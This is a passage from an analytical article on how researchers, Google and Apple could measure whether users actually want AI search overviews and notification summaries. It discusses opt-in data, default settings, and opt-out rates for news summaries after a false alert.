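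Google should have some relevant data from its opt-in experiment with AI answers. People who volunteer for an experiment are more enthusiastic than the public, but it would still be useful to know what share of them left and how soon.

Outside researchers could partly measure whether users want Overviews by extending the method Agarwal and Sen used. At the end of the two weeks, they could tell participants what the extension had been doing and let them keep it. Choosing to keep hiding Overviews takes a little effort, so it is better evidence than an answer to a pollster.

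### Apple's summaries

All of these surveys and experiments concern search engines or chatbots, and opinions about those may not carry over to notifications. A search result answers a question the user has just asked, while a notification summary condenses messages the user would have received anyway. Apple intends people to read the summary without opening the messages, so an unopened message is an even weaker sign of trust than an unopened link. The user may have learned from the summary that nothing was urgent.

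Apple can find out what people want more easily than Google can, because its users can already turn summaries off. But the share who do so would fairly measure what people choose only where they actually had to decide. In iOS 26, Apple seems to have asked some users and turned summaries on automatically for others. If far more people in the second group had summaries on a month later, much of the difference would be due to the default, though the groups may also have differed in other ways.

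Because news summaries have their own setting, Apple could also see whether the false alerts damaged confidence. If most people accept summaries for messages but refuse them for news, they have probably heard about the errors or taken the red warning seriously, since people who simply find summaries annoying would tend to refuse them everywhere. If the number of British owners who turned off summaries for the BBC News app jumped in the weeks after the false Mangione alert, without a similar jump for their messaging apps, that would be good evidence that Apple had lost some trust because of the error.
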